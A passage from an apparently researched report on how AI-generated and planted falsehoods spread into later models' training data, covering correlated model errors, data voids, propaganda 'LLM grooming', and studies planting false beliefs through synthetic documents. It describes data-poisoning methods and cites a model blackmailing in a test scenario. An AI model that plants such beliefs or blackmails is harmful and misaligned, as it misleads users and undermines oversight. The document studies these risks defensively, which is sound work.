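| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

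A careful reader could use the formula to discount repeated claims. Pretraining doesn't do this, because it depends on how often a claim appears and not on where the pages got it. A thousand correlated pages can therefore influence a model far more than their value as evidence justifies. This also applies to correct pages, many of which may rely on the same few reference works.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong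 on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators counted as 5.79 independent annotators.

Newer models make fewer errors, but those errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, chose correctly 91–93% of the time and had an average error correlation of 0.56. Five small open models averaged 66% accuracy and had an error correlation of 0.20.

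Newer models can make fewer shared errors in total despite the higher correlation between their errors. If two models each have an error rate of *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong on the same question is *e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*). That chance is about 16% for two of the small models and 5% for two of the newer ones. Shared errors make up a larger share of the newer models' errors, but these models make far fewer errors overall, which partly supports the sceptic.

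Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the correlation. If 4% of the answers marked as correct were wrong, models with a measured accuracy of 92% and otherwise independent errors would still show a correlation of about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues also caution that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### Agreement on multiple-choice questions

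The largest comparison of wrong answers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined 71 models on the public Helm leaderboard and 349 on a public Hugging Face leaderboard, each with more than 12,000 questions. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

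Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. One likely reason is that accurate models no longer make careless errors, so their remaining errors come mainly from tempting misconceptions and faulty questions.

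Models with different names can also be more closely related than they appear. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

Agreement was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

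The agreement expected by chance depends on how the researchers calculated the 87%. If it is the rate at which pairs of models chose the same wrong option, two models choosing randomly among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, five models choosing randomly would average about 56%. Either way, the models agreed much more than chance would explain.

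Multiple-choice tests still exaggerate how often models would make the same mistake in ordinary use, because they offer only a few wrong answers, which test writers usually try to make tempting. Models may also favour certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this preference was the largest shared pattern among 24 models apart from overall skill, although the result depended on one very small model.

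Letter preferences probably do not explain most of the agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed. That is 67%, compared with the 31% expected from each model's letter preferences, though 15 questions is a very small sample.

Some apparent errors are correct answers to flawed questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option marked wrong, but six of those questions had a wrong official answer or more than one correct option. Across the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%.

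### Answers in the models' own words

Models that write their own answers can make many more different mistakes. How often these recur depends strongly on the kind of answer.

Invented citations mostly vary between models and between repeated requests to the same model. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references and searched for them in three databases. Only 16.5% of the titles given by just one model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Similarly, when Naser gave one model the same request three times, 28.6% of the references it gave only once matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it repeated. Many of the unmatched references were distorted versions of real works rather than complete inventions, but even the distortions rarely recurred.

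It is less clear how often invented citations recur after publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that four large research collections would contain 146,932 invented citations from 2025 alone, spread thinly over many papers. They treated a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. Their count could therefore have missed invented titles that many authors copied, which are the ones that matter most for recirculation.

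Invented software packages recur much more often. A package is a ready-made piece of code that programmers download by name from a public registry. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models from four companies about 40,000 programming requests each. Together, the models mentioned 2,282 different packages that did not exist. All five invented the same 104 of these names, which accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or about 42%. Each of the 104 names appeared about 26 times on average, while the others appeared fewer than twice.

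Counts of distinct errors can be misleading. Churilov cites an earlier study in which 81% of the invented package names were each produced by only one model, which seems to support the sceptic. But that figure gives a name that appears once as much weight as one that appears hundreds of times, whereas training text reflects how often each name is mentioned.

Churilov suggests that models invent the same names because web tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, and because models may extend naming conventions to packages that do not follow them. Just over half of the 104 names differed from a real package's name by a single edit, such as one changed letter. Models could also make the same mistake about an ordinary fact when one wrong answer is especially plausible, but no wrong opening date for a bridge is much more plausible than the others.

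Language models solving Dutch word puzzles repeated some wrong answers, but most were rare. In *The Shared Word* (2026), the models had to find a single word that fitted three clues. They gave 18,866 different answers that did not match the answer key. The researchers checked 532 that had each occurred at least six times and accepted only three as correct. At least 529 wrong answers therefore recurred, some perhaps because the same model saw the same puzzle in several experiments.

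Models can also err in the same direction without giving the same answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.64–0.67 between the errors of pairs of models, using measures that limit the influence of extreme values. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. Part of the correlation between forecasting errors is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction.

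Such shared biases make averages less reliable, but they matter less for dilution. Ten models that all overestimate a number may still give ten different numbers, so none of the wrong answers becomes common.

Models may fail on the same question but give different answers. *HalluScore* (2026) found that many models made up facts in response to the same difficult questions. GPT-5 shared fewer of these failures, with an overlap often below 35%. The benchmark did not measure whether two failing models gave the same false answer, so GPT-5's low overlap does not necessarily contradict the finding that accurate models agree more when they are wrong.

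A second chatbot might add similar details to the invented medical syndrome from the previous section. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), 13 models wrote questions about concepts they had made up and then answered each other's questions. They chose the intended answer 54% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This was again a multiple-choice test, but the result suggests that models may develop the same fiction in similar ways.

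### What happens when models learn from consistent errors

In Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory maths solutions, described earlier, the 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability against solutions with random errors, but had essentially no preference for them over solutions that followed one consistent false rule. Without an adjustment for length, the four models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 43.5–48.8% of the probability against the false rule. These figures were below 50% partly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and models tend to give shorter text a higher probability.

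To calculate these percentages, Krestnikov divided the probability of the correct solution by the combined probability of that solution and every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced. For random errors, each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average.

Another common method compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. This exaggerates a model's preference for the truth when errors vary, because the probability of a wrong answer is split among them. In such a comparison, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution over random errors 87.4% of the time.

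The first version of the paper used such comparisons to argue that models favour truth because one set of true rules is easier to compress than many unrelated errors. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the experiments as evidence for this, because the correct solution's share of the total probability did not rise with the comparison scores.

A chatbot that gives its most likely answer still benefits when the probability of error is split among different wrong answers. When the 86-million-parameter models solved 500 test problems this way, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained on consistent errors got 35.5%.

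Errors can also be consistent without being identical. In another experiment, the wrong answer varied between problems, but a digit in each problem determined it. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters assigned the correct solution only 43–45% of the probability, compared with about 55–57% for random errors. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong answer the pattern predicted.

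A comparable mistake about bridges would be to give the year construction began instead of the year the bridge opened. The wrong years would differ from bridge to bridge, but a later model might learn to make the same substitution for other bridges.

All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, but the finding about consistent errors extends beyond maths. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, with half of the training text altered by consistent replacements, such as "Japan" for every mention of "France". The models favoured the original paragraph in only 46–49% of comparisons, so they did not favour the truth there either.

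### Which falsehoods dilution can handle

The sceptic can dismiss most errors that vary each time, such as invented citations and random dates, as long as a reasonable amount of correct text exists. With an agreement rate of 5%, the most common wrong answer would appear on at most about 22% of the false pages. The correct answer would then remain the most common until about 82% of all pages were false.

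This protection ends if people copy one of the errors. When fifty sites repeat a wrong date that only one model produced, the same error enters the training text of many later models.

A single popular chatbot could have the same effect by giving many users the same wrong answer. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, leaving out the passages that contained the answers and randomizing the order of the options. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

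Dilution also protects poorly against errors that different models share, such as tempting misconceptions and plausible names for software packages that do not exist. Even these errors must outnumber the correct text before they become the most likely answer, which is unlikely for a subject as well documented as a famous battle.

Deception that repeats one false story probably belongs with these correlated errors. This is an inference, because Krestnikov's models learned from mathematical mistakes and altered encyclopedia text, and the studies of agreement did not test deception. But someone who wants others to believe a false story, such as a data-poisoning attacker, has good reason to keep its details consistent on every page. The same would apply to an AI system that gave many users the same false account.

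## Facts with few sources

Suppose three web pages correctly name the engineer who designed a small-town bridge, and five AI-written pages copy one wrong name. A model that had learned all eight pages and gave each name as often as it appears in them would be wrong in five answers out of eight, or 62.5% of the time, while a model that always gave its most likely answer would be wrong every time.

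With so few pages about the engineer, each one has a large effect. A sixth false page would raise the false share by about 4 percentage points. For the famous battle, which has 10,000 correct pages, one more false page would raise the share by only about 0.01 points. Corrections have just as large an effect, since three more correct pages about the engineer would put the right name ahead, six to five.

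Dilution fails here because there are too few accurate sources to outweigh the false ones. The sceptic can still argue that models rarely learn anything from eight pages, and that hardly anyone asks who designed the bridge.

### How accuracy depends on the number of documents

The classic study of rare facts is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023). They used name-recognition software to count the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training text contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000.

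These counts overstate how many documents state the answer. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. A fact with ten relevant documents, such as the bridge's engineer, is therefore probably stated in about three of them.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the C4 corpus, deleted every document relevant to 100 questions from each frequency band, and trained the model again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the original model had mostly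 got those wrong too.

That last result supports the sceptic's case. If a model is wrong about a rare fact 75% of the time, inherited errors can lower its accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. Much of the time, a recirculated falsehood would only replace an error the model would have made anyway. However, an inherited wrong name would be the same in every model that learned it and could accumulate on the web. The researchers prompted the models to answer every question, so the tests do not show how often a model would otherwise have declined.

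Switching to another developer's model may not help much. The researchers ranked the trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five separately built corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. A fact with little text in one corpus usually has little in the others.

These models were from 2022, and larger ones learn rarer facts. But size alone seems to close the gap slowly. The researchers estimated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on rare questions, if the trend holds that far. In a 2026 test of scholarly references, Smith and colleagues found that newer models, too, do worse on subjects with little literature.

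In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the later research and find that rare facts are lost at every stage. Some are lost when rare material is overwritten, as described earlier. Software also splits rare names into many fragments, which makes them harder to learn. When a chatbot composes an answer, it often discards the least likely continuations, which can include a correct but rare name. The same cut-off protects well-covered facts, since it would remove a wrong date for the battle if that date had a probability of 0.2%.

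Badhe and colleagues also point out that people can often catch errors on common subjects because other sources disagree, but rare subjects lack this safeguard. They warn that AI text could gradually erase rare facts from the web, but the evidence they cite is mostly about model collapse, not new falsehoods.

### Rarity protects in training and exposes in search

Rarity has two opposite effects on a false statement. A model may never learn it, as the frequency thresholds measured by Gu and colleagues imply, but if the model does learn it, little or nothing contradicts it. Let *L* be the chance that a model learns anything usable from the pages about a fact, *F* the number of false pages and *C* the number of correct ones. For a model that matches the frequencies it has learned,

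chance of an inherited error = *L* × *F*/(*F* + *C*)

The table applies this to four facts. The page counts and the values of *L* are invented.

| Fact | Correct pages | False pages | *L* | False share | Chance of an inherited error through training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date of the bridge | 0 | 1 | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Engineer of the bridge | 3 | 5 | 15% | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Origin of a regional festival | 60 | 20 | 70% | 25% | 17.5% |
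| Date of the battle | 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The risk through training is greatest for the festival, which is obscure enough for errors to compete with accurate sources but common enough for the model to learn the errors. Larger models would have a higher *L* for the rarest facts, so the bridge would also be at risk.

Search removes the protection, because a chatbot that looks up the bridge's opening date only has to find the one page about it. If it relied on one relevant page chosen at random, its chance of error would equal the share of relevant pages that are false, and the bridge date would go from one of the safest facts in the table to the riskiest.

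Retrieval is still the best remedy for errors about rare facts when the documents are sound. Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs from Wikipedia with each question, and accuracy improved most on the rarest facts. But the search covered only Wikipedia, which has editors. On the open web, the same method would retrieve the five false pages about the engineer along with the three correct ones.

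### Data voids and Russian propaganda

A *data void* is a question for which searches find little or no reliable material. The term comes from research on search engines. Its best-known application to chatbots concerns the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based websites that republish false claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, according to *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025). Sadeghi is NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, and the company sells AI developers a product for blocking such claims. NewsGuard called the network's activity "LLM grooming", which means deliberately flooding the web with falsehoods so that AI systems will absorb them.

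Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. Using four instances of each chatbot in each city, they collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

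The citations depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

No chatbot cited Pravda when asked whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, but Copilot cited it in all eight answers about whether the US was developing biological weapons in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite such sites when they find nothing better, and that grooming would have produced citations across all types of question.

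The pattern is plausible, but the 416 answers provide less evidence for it than they seem to. All 34 citations came from five combinations of a question and a chatbot, and Copilot supplied 28 of them. We also can't learn much about the false answers from the citations, because Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. The researchers doubt that the chatbots made up these answers, partly because several supported the same claims. But each question named the claim and asked for a yes or no, so two chatbots could agree just by both wrongly answering yes.

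Data voids and grooming can also occur together. Grooming floods the web with false pages, a void means there are few correct ones, and the share of pages that are false depends on both. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but they think the Pravda network copies content too indiscriminately to be doing so.

### Why one audit found 33% and the other 5%

Much of the gap comes from differences in the prompts. Alyukov and colleagues mixed obscure claims with widely debunked ones. They describe NewsGuard's prompts as obscure and designed to get past safety filters. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, and that it counted some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation.

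The wording of a question can change an audit's result even when the subject stays the same. For *Talking points*, an investigation by the think tank ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for one. Only two links led to the Pravda network. These are citation rates, not error rates, but they show that an auditor can more than double a headline figure by choosing slanted questions.

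But the choice of claims cannot explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 questions from Alyukov and colleagues came from NewsGuard's own audit. Even if all 21 false answers had been to those five questions, the rate for them would have been 21 in 160, or 13%. The rest of the gap must come from the wording, the scoring, the six or more other chatbots that NewsGuard tested, or changes to the chatbots between the audits.

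Both sides of the dispute report that chatbots do well on heavily covered events. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots repeated a Russian media report that Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor, had been killed in a missile strike in January 2025. No such instructor existed. As with the invented medical syndrome described earlier, almost nothing else on the web used the name. The only exceptions were references to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the US.

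Thin coverage can also affect a whole language. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially prone to citing Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between languages, but tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of which have plenty of reliable news.

All this is evidence about AI errors only by analogy, because people invented most of the propaganda and spread it on purpose. The analogy exaggerates the danger because an accidental error about a bridge doesn't have 150 websites repeating it. It also understates the danger, because fact-checkers look for Russian propaganda and developers train chatbots to challenge it, but nobody is checking whether a chatbot named the wrong engineer for the bridge.

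### An AI encyclopedia as a source

Evidence about Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is more directly about AI text, because an AI system writes the articles and readers can only suggest changes. *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, a Guardian report from January 2026 republished by Ammon News, describes the newspaper's tests of GPT-5.2. The model cited Grokipedia nine times in reply to more than a dozen questions, on subjects including the pay of Iran's Basij militia, the ownership of an Iranian foundation and the life of the historian Richard Evans.

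ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on well-covered subjects such as HIV/AIDS or the attack on the US Capitol, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. But its answers about Evans repeated claims that had already been discredited, a documented case of one AI system passing on another's false text. The word "discredited" suggests that the claims circulated before Grokipedia existed. If so, people may have made them first.

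The sceptic can fairly reply that Grokipedia is a minor source. The marketing software company Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of it in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, or about one for every 70, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). But if Grokipedia's citations cluster on obscure questions, as they did in the Guardian's small test, the overall ratio understates its influence on those questions.

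An AI encyclopedia can also add correct text where there was little before. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) concludes that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, despite Grokipedia's many errors. But those errors may last. In *grokipedia*, a page of their Techdirt posts, Masnick and Moody report a Lawfare investigation that found Grokipedia had basically stopped accepting updates in April 2026. Even a simple correction about SpaceX's stock market listing stayed "in review".

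### A nonsense phrase that models learned

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two accidents. Software that digitised papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

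The researchers tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it years later. The team compared public information about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the phrase's most likely route into the models.

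This result suggests that models can learn even some rare errors. The team describes only four papers containing the phrase from before GPT-3's release in 2020, although copies of them may have appeared on many pages. However, completing a passage from the original paper is an easier test than answering an ordinary question about microscopy, because a model that had memorized the passage could pass and still write "scanning electron microscopy" everywhere else.

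It is less certain that AI models put the phrase into later papers. Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it by April 2025, and the number had grown in the 2020s. AI writing tools are a likely cause, but so are further translation errors and copying. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that most of the first papers found had authors in Iran, and that an investigator suspected a network of fraudsters who plagiarised machine-generated text.

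Human checks did not reliably stop the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Springer Nature retracted one paper, but Elsevier first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and later issued a correction. Still, 22 papers is very few, and experts interviewed for Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* worried more about such errors building up than about this one.

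### A disease that never existed

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would adopt it. She and her team posted two fake studies on a preprint server, which hosts papers before peer review, and mentioned the disease in a few blog posts. The studies' lead author had a name that translates as "the Lying Loser" and worked at a university that does not exist. The text included a statement that the whole paper was made up.

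In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls expecting so few mentions to have no effect, but chatbots picked the disease up. When she described red eyelids, they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, a Nurse.org article, adds that chatbots elaborated on the condition and told users to see an ophthalmologist.

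The order of the suggestions fits the frequency account. Many pages link red eyelids to conjunctivitis, so common symptoms alone did not bring up the invented disease. It appeared once the details had narrowed the question to one that hardly any other pages covered.

A peer-reviewed paper then cited bixonimania as an emerging condition without adding any evidence for it, and Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots treat it as more credible. The interview gives no counts of how often each chatbot mentioned the disease, and it does not separate what models had learned in training from what they found by searching.

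A person invented bixonimania, and scanning software produced the microscopy phrase, so neither began as a language model's error. Daniel Griffin's two false chatbot answers about Claude Shannon, described at the start, remain a clearer example of the full loop. The newer cases add evidence that a handful of pages can be enough for a model to repeat an error when no other page uses the same words.

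### How much it matters if few people ask

Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users are unlikely to meet such falsehoods. A user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. This is a good argument about Russian propaganda, but the second condition mostly doesn't apply to falsehoods about a bridge or an eye condition, because safeguards against disinformation are unlikely to catch an ordinary-looking date or diagnosis.

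The claim that few people ask about obscure facts may be true of each fact but not of all of them together, because there are so many. Suppose there are a million facts, and the number of questions about each is inversely proportional to its popularity rank. The 1,000 most popular facts would attract 52% of all questions, and the other 999,000 would attract 48%. The least popular 900,000 would still attract 16%. Real questions may be more concentrated on popular facts than this. Alyukov and colleagues note that evidence on how people use chatbots is limited, and they want AI companies to release aggregated data.

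Users are also least able to catch errors on specialised subjects. To illustrate how much this could matter, if 1% of a million questions concerned thinly covered facts, there would be 10,000 such questions.

| | Well-covered facts | Thinly covered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Rate of inherited errors | 0.1% | 10% |
| Inherited errors | 990 | 1,000 |
| Share that users notice | 90% | 10% |
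| Errors that users miss | 99 | 900 |

Users would miss about one error per thousand questions, which the sceptic could reasonably call minor, but 90% of the missed errors would come from 1% of the questions. If those questions concerned rare diseases or local laws, where Badhe and colleagues report that models already perform poorly, the low average would do little to show that the problem is minor.

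Telling users to check the answer helps less when a fact has few sources. Before the hoax became public, someone who searched for bixonimania would probably have found the fake studies, the blog posts and perhaps the peer-reviewed paper, all of which seemed to confirm the chatbot's answer. News outlets have since published articles that call the disease fake. It took only a few to correct the record, but the inventor already knew that the disease was fake and wanted people to find out.

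## Whether post-training removes inherited falsehoods

The sceptic's correction argument relies first on post-training to deal with falsehoods that get through filtering and pretraining. Developers can train a model to give the right answer, to decline questions it cannot answer reliably, or to check its answer by reasoning before it replies.

Training a model on correct answers fixes only the falsehoods that trainers thought of, so it can correct popular myths but probably not a wrong opening date for a small-town bridge. Abstaining and reasoning are general habits, so they can help with facts that no trainer considered. But both depend on what the model learned in pretraining. A model abstains only if it is unsure, and reasoning can replace a falsehood only if the model also learned the truth or something that contradicts the falsehood.

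### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training seems to change how a model uses its stored facts more than it changes the facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B stored facts in almost the same places before and after post-training. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Rome is not in France". Simple classifiers could separate true from false statements almost perfectly using each model's internal states. But several models answered poorly before post-training, which fixed this.

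This supports the sceptic, because the improvement presumably covered many statements nobody had corrected individually. But post-training only taught the models to use information they already held, so it would not help a model whose only stored date for the bridge is 1894.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested more directly whether planted beliefs survive post-training. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on ordinary web text mixed with AI-written documents that treated invented entities as real, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples of conversation, science and programming. The finished model gave the invented entities a 94–95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for a model trained the same way without those documents. The post-training was light by commercial standards and included no reinforcement learning, in which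 a model learns from rewards.

Planted values faded more than planted facts. In Nutter and colleagues' 120-billion-parameter model, documents about good conduct had cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 19% to 0%. After training on sample conversations, the rate was 31.5%, close to the 37% of a model that had never seen the documents. Graf and colleagues found that post-training also removed most of the effect of the brand promotion they had planted, but the false comparisons planted by Zhang, Rando and colleagues persisted. One likely reason is that post-training includes many examples of how an assistant should behave and make recommendations, but almost none about a particular invented company or bridge.

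### When a model declines to answer

Abstention works best when a model's sources disagree. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer only when its best answer has a probability of at least 70%, and the probability of each answer matches the share of relevant training pages that give it. Five pages name the wrong engineer for the bridge and three name the right one, so the wrong name has a probability of 62.5% and the model declines to answer. Sixty pages about the regional festival are correct and 20 are false, so the correct answer has a probability of 75% and the model gives it. The only page on the opening date wrongly gives 1894, so the model repeats that date with complete confidence.

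A model that inherits the false date 1894 makes an extra error only if it would otherwise have declined to answer. Training models to decline when they are unsure can therefore reduce total errors while making recirculated falsehoods responsible for more of the remaining ones.

Models' habit of declining to answer also doesn't extend to every kind of question. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 Nano declined most requests to state poorly covered facts, but not questions that asked it to confirm a proposed answer. A model that would decline to say when a bridge opened may still answer yes to "Did the bridge open in 1894?"

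### Checking an answer by reasoning

Models have often stored the facts they get wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text up to the point where the fact appears, and as recalled if the model could supply it in answer to four differently worded questions without that text.

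GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models designed to reason, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. For Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-viewed fifth.

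This is good evidence that post-training can raise average accuracy without anyone correcting individual facts. But all the facts came from Wikipedia, so the stored answer was nearly always right. Reasoning recovered at most about 20% of the facts that models had not stored. If a model has stored only 1894, better recall would presumably make it give that date more reliably.

Reasoning could also help if models recognise a correct answer more reliably than they produce one. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, when asked about the scores of basketball games from around 2013, stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The model could in principle propose several scores and discard those it rejects.

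A model trained on a correction can still accept the old error. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then trained them on changed answers. The models stated the new answers but confirmed both old and new answers as correct. The new training text contained no statement that the old answers were wrong. So a model trained to say that the bridge opened in 1911 might still agree that it opened in 1894.

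The researchers saw a weaker version of this in commercial models, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. The models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given position a week earlier or later.

More reasoning effort did not close the gap between stating and verifying facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Calderon and colleagues did report gains from reasoning, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared different levels of effort. Most of the benefit may come from the first bit of reasoning.

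### How firmly planted facts hold

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether scrutiny would make a model abandon a planted falsehood. For each of 24 false claims, they trained an already post-trained model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 AI-written documents supporting the claim. The claims ranged from plausible news events to obvious errors, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

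The researchers then challenged the model in three ways. They told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They asked it to find the mistakes in a text containing the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Most of the plausible claims survived all three challenges, while the obvious errors survived less often.

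Longer reasoning barely helped. The team planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the planted claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F but still ended on the planted figure of 450°F.

The planted claims usually became established only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which gave background and reasons as well as the claim. An accidental error would rarely have that much support. But plausible claims were easier to plant than implausible ones, and a wrong year for a small-town bridge is plausible. The planted claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones, so the problem may not disappear with scale.

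Slocum and colleagues put a statement at the top of each document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both labels weakened the model's belief in the obvious errors but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible claims, even though it easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. The model did not come to believe the claims when it was instead trained on conversations in which it was told to pretend they were true.

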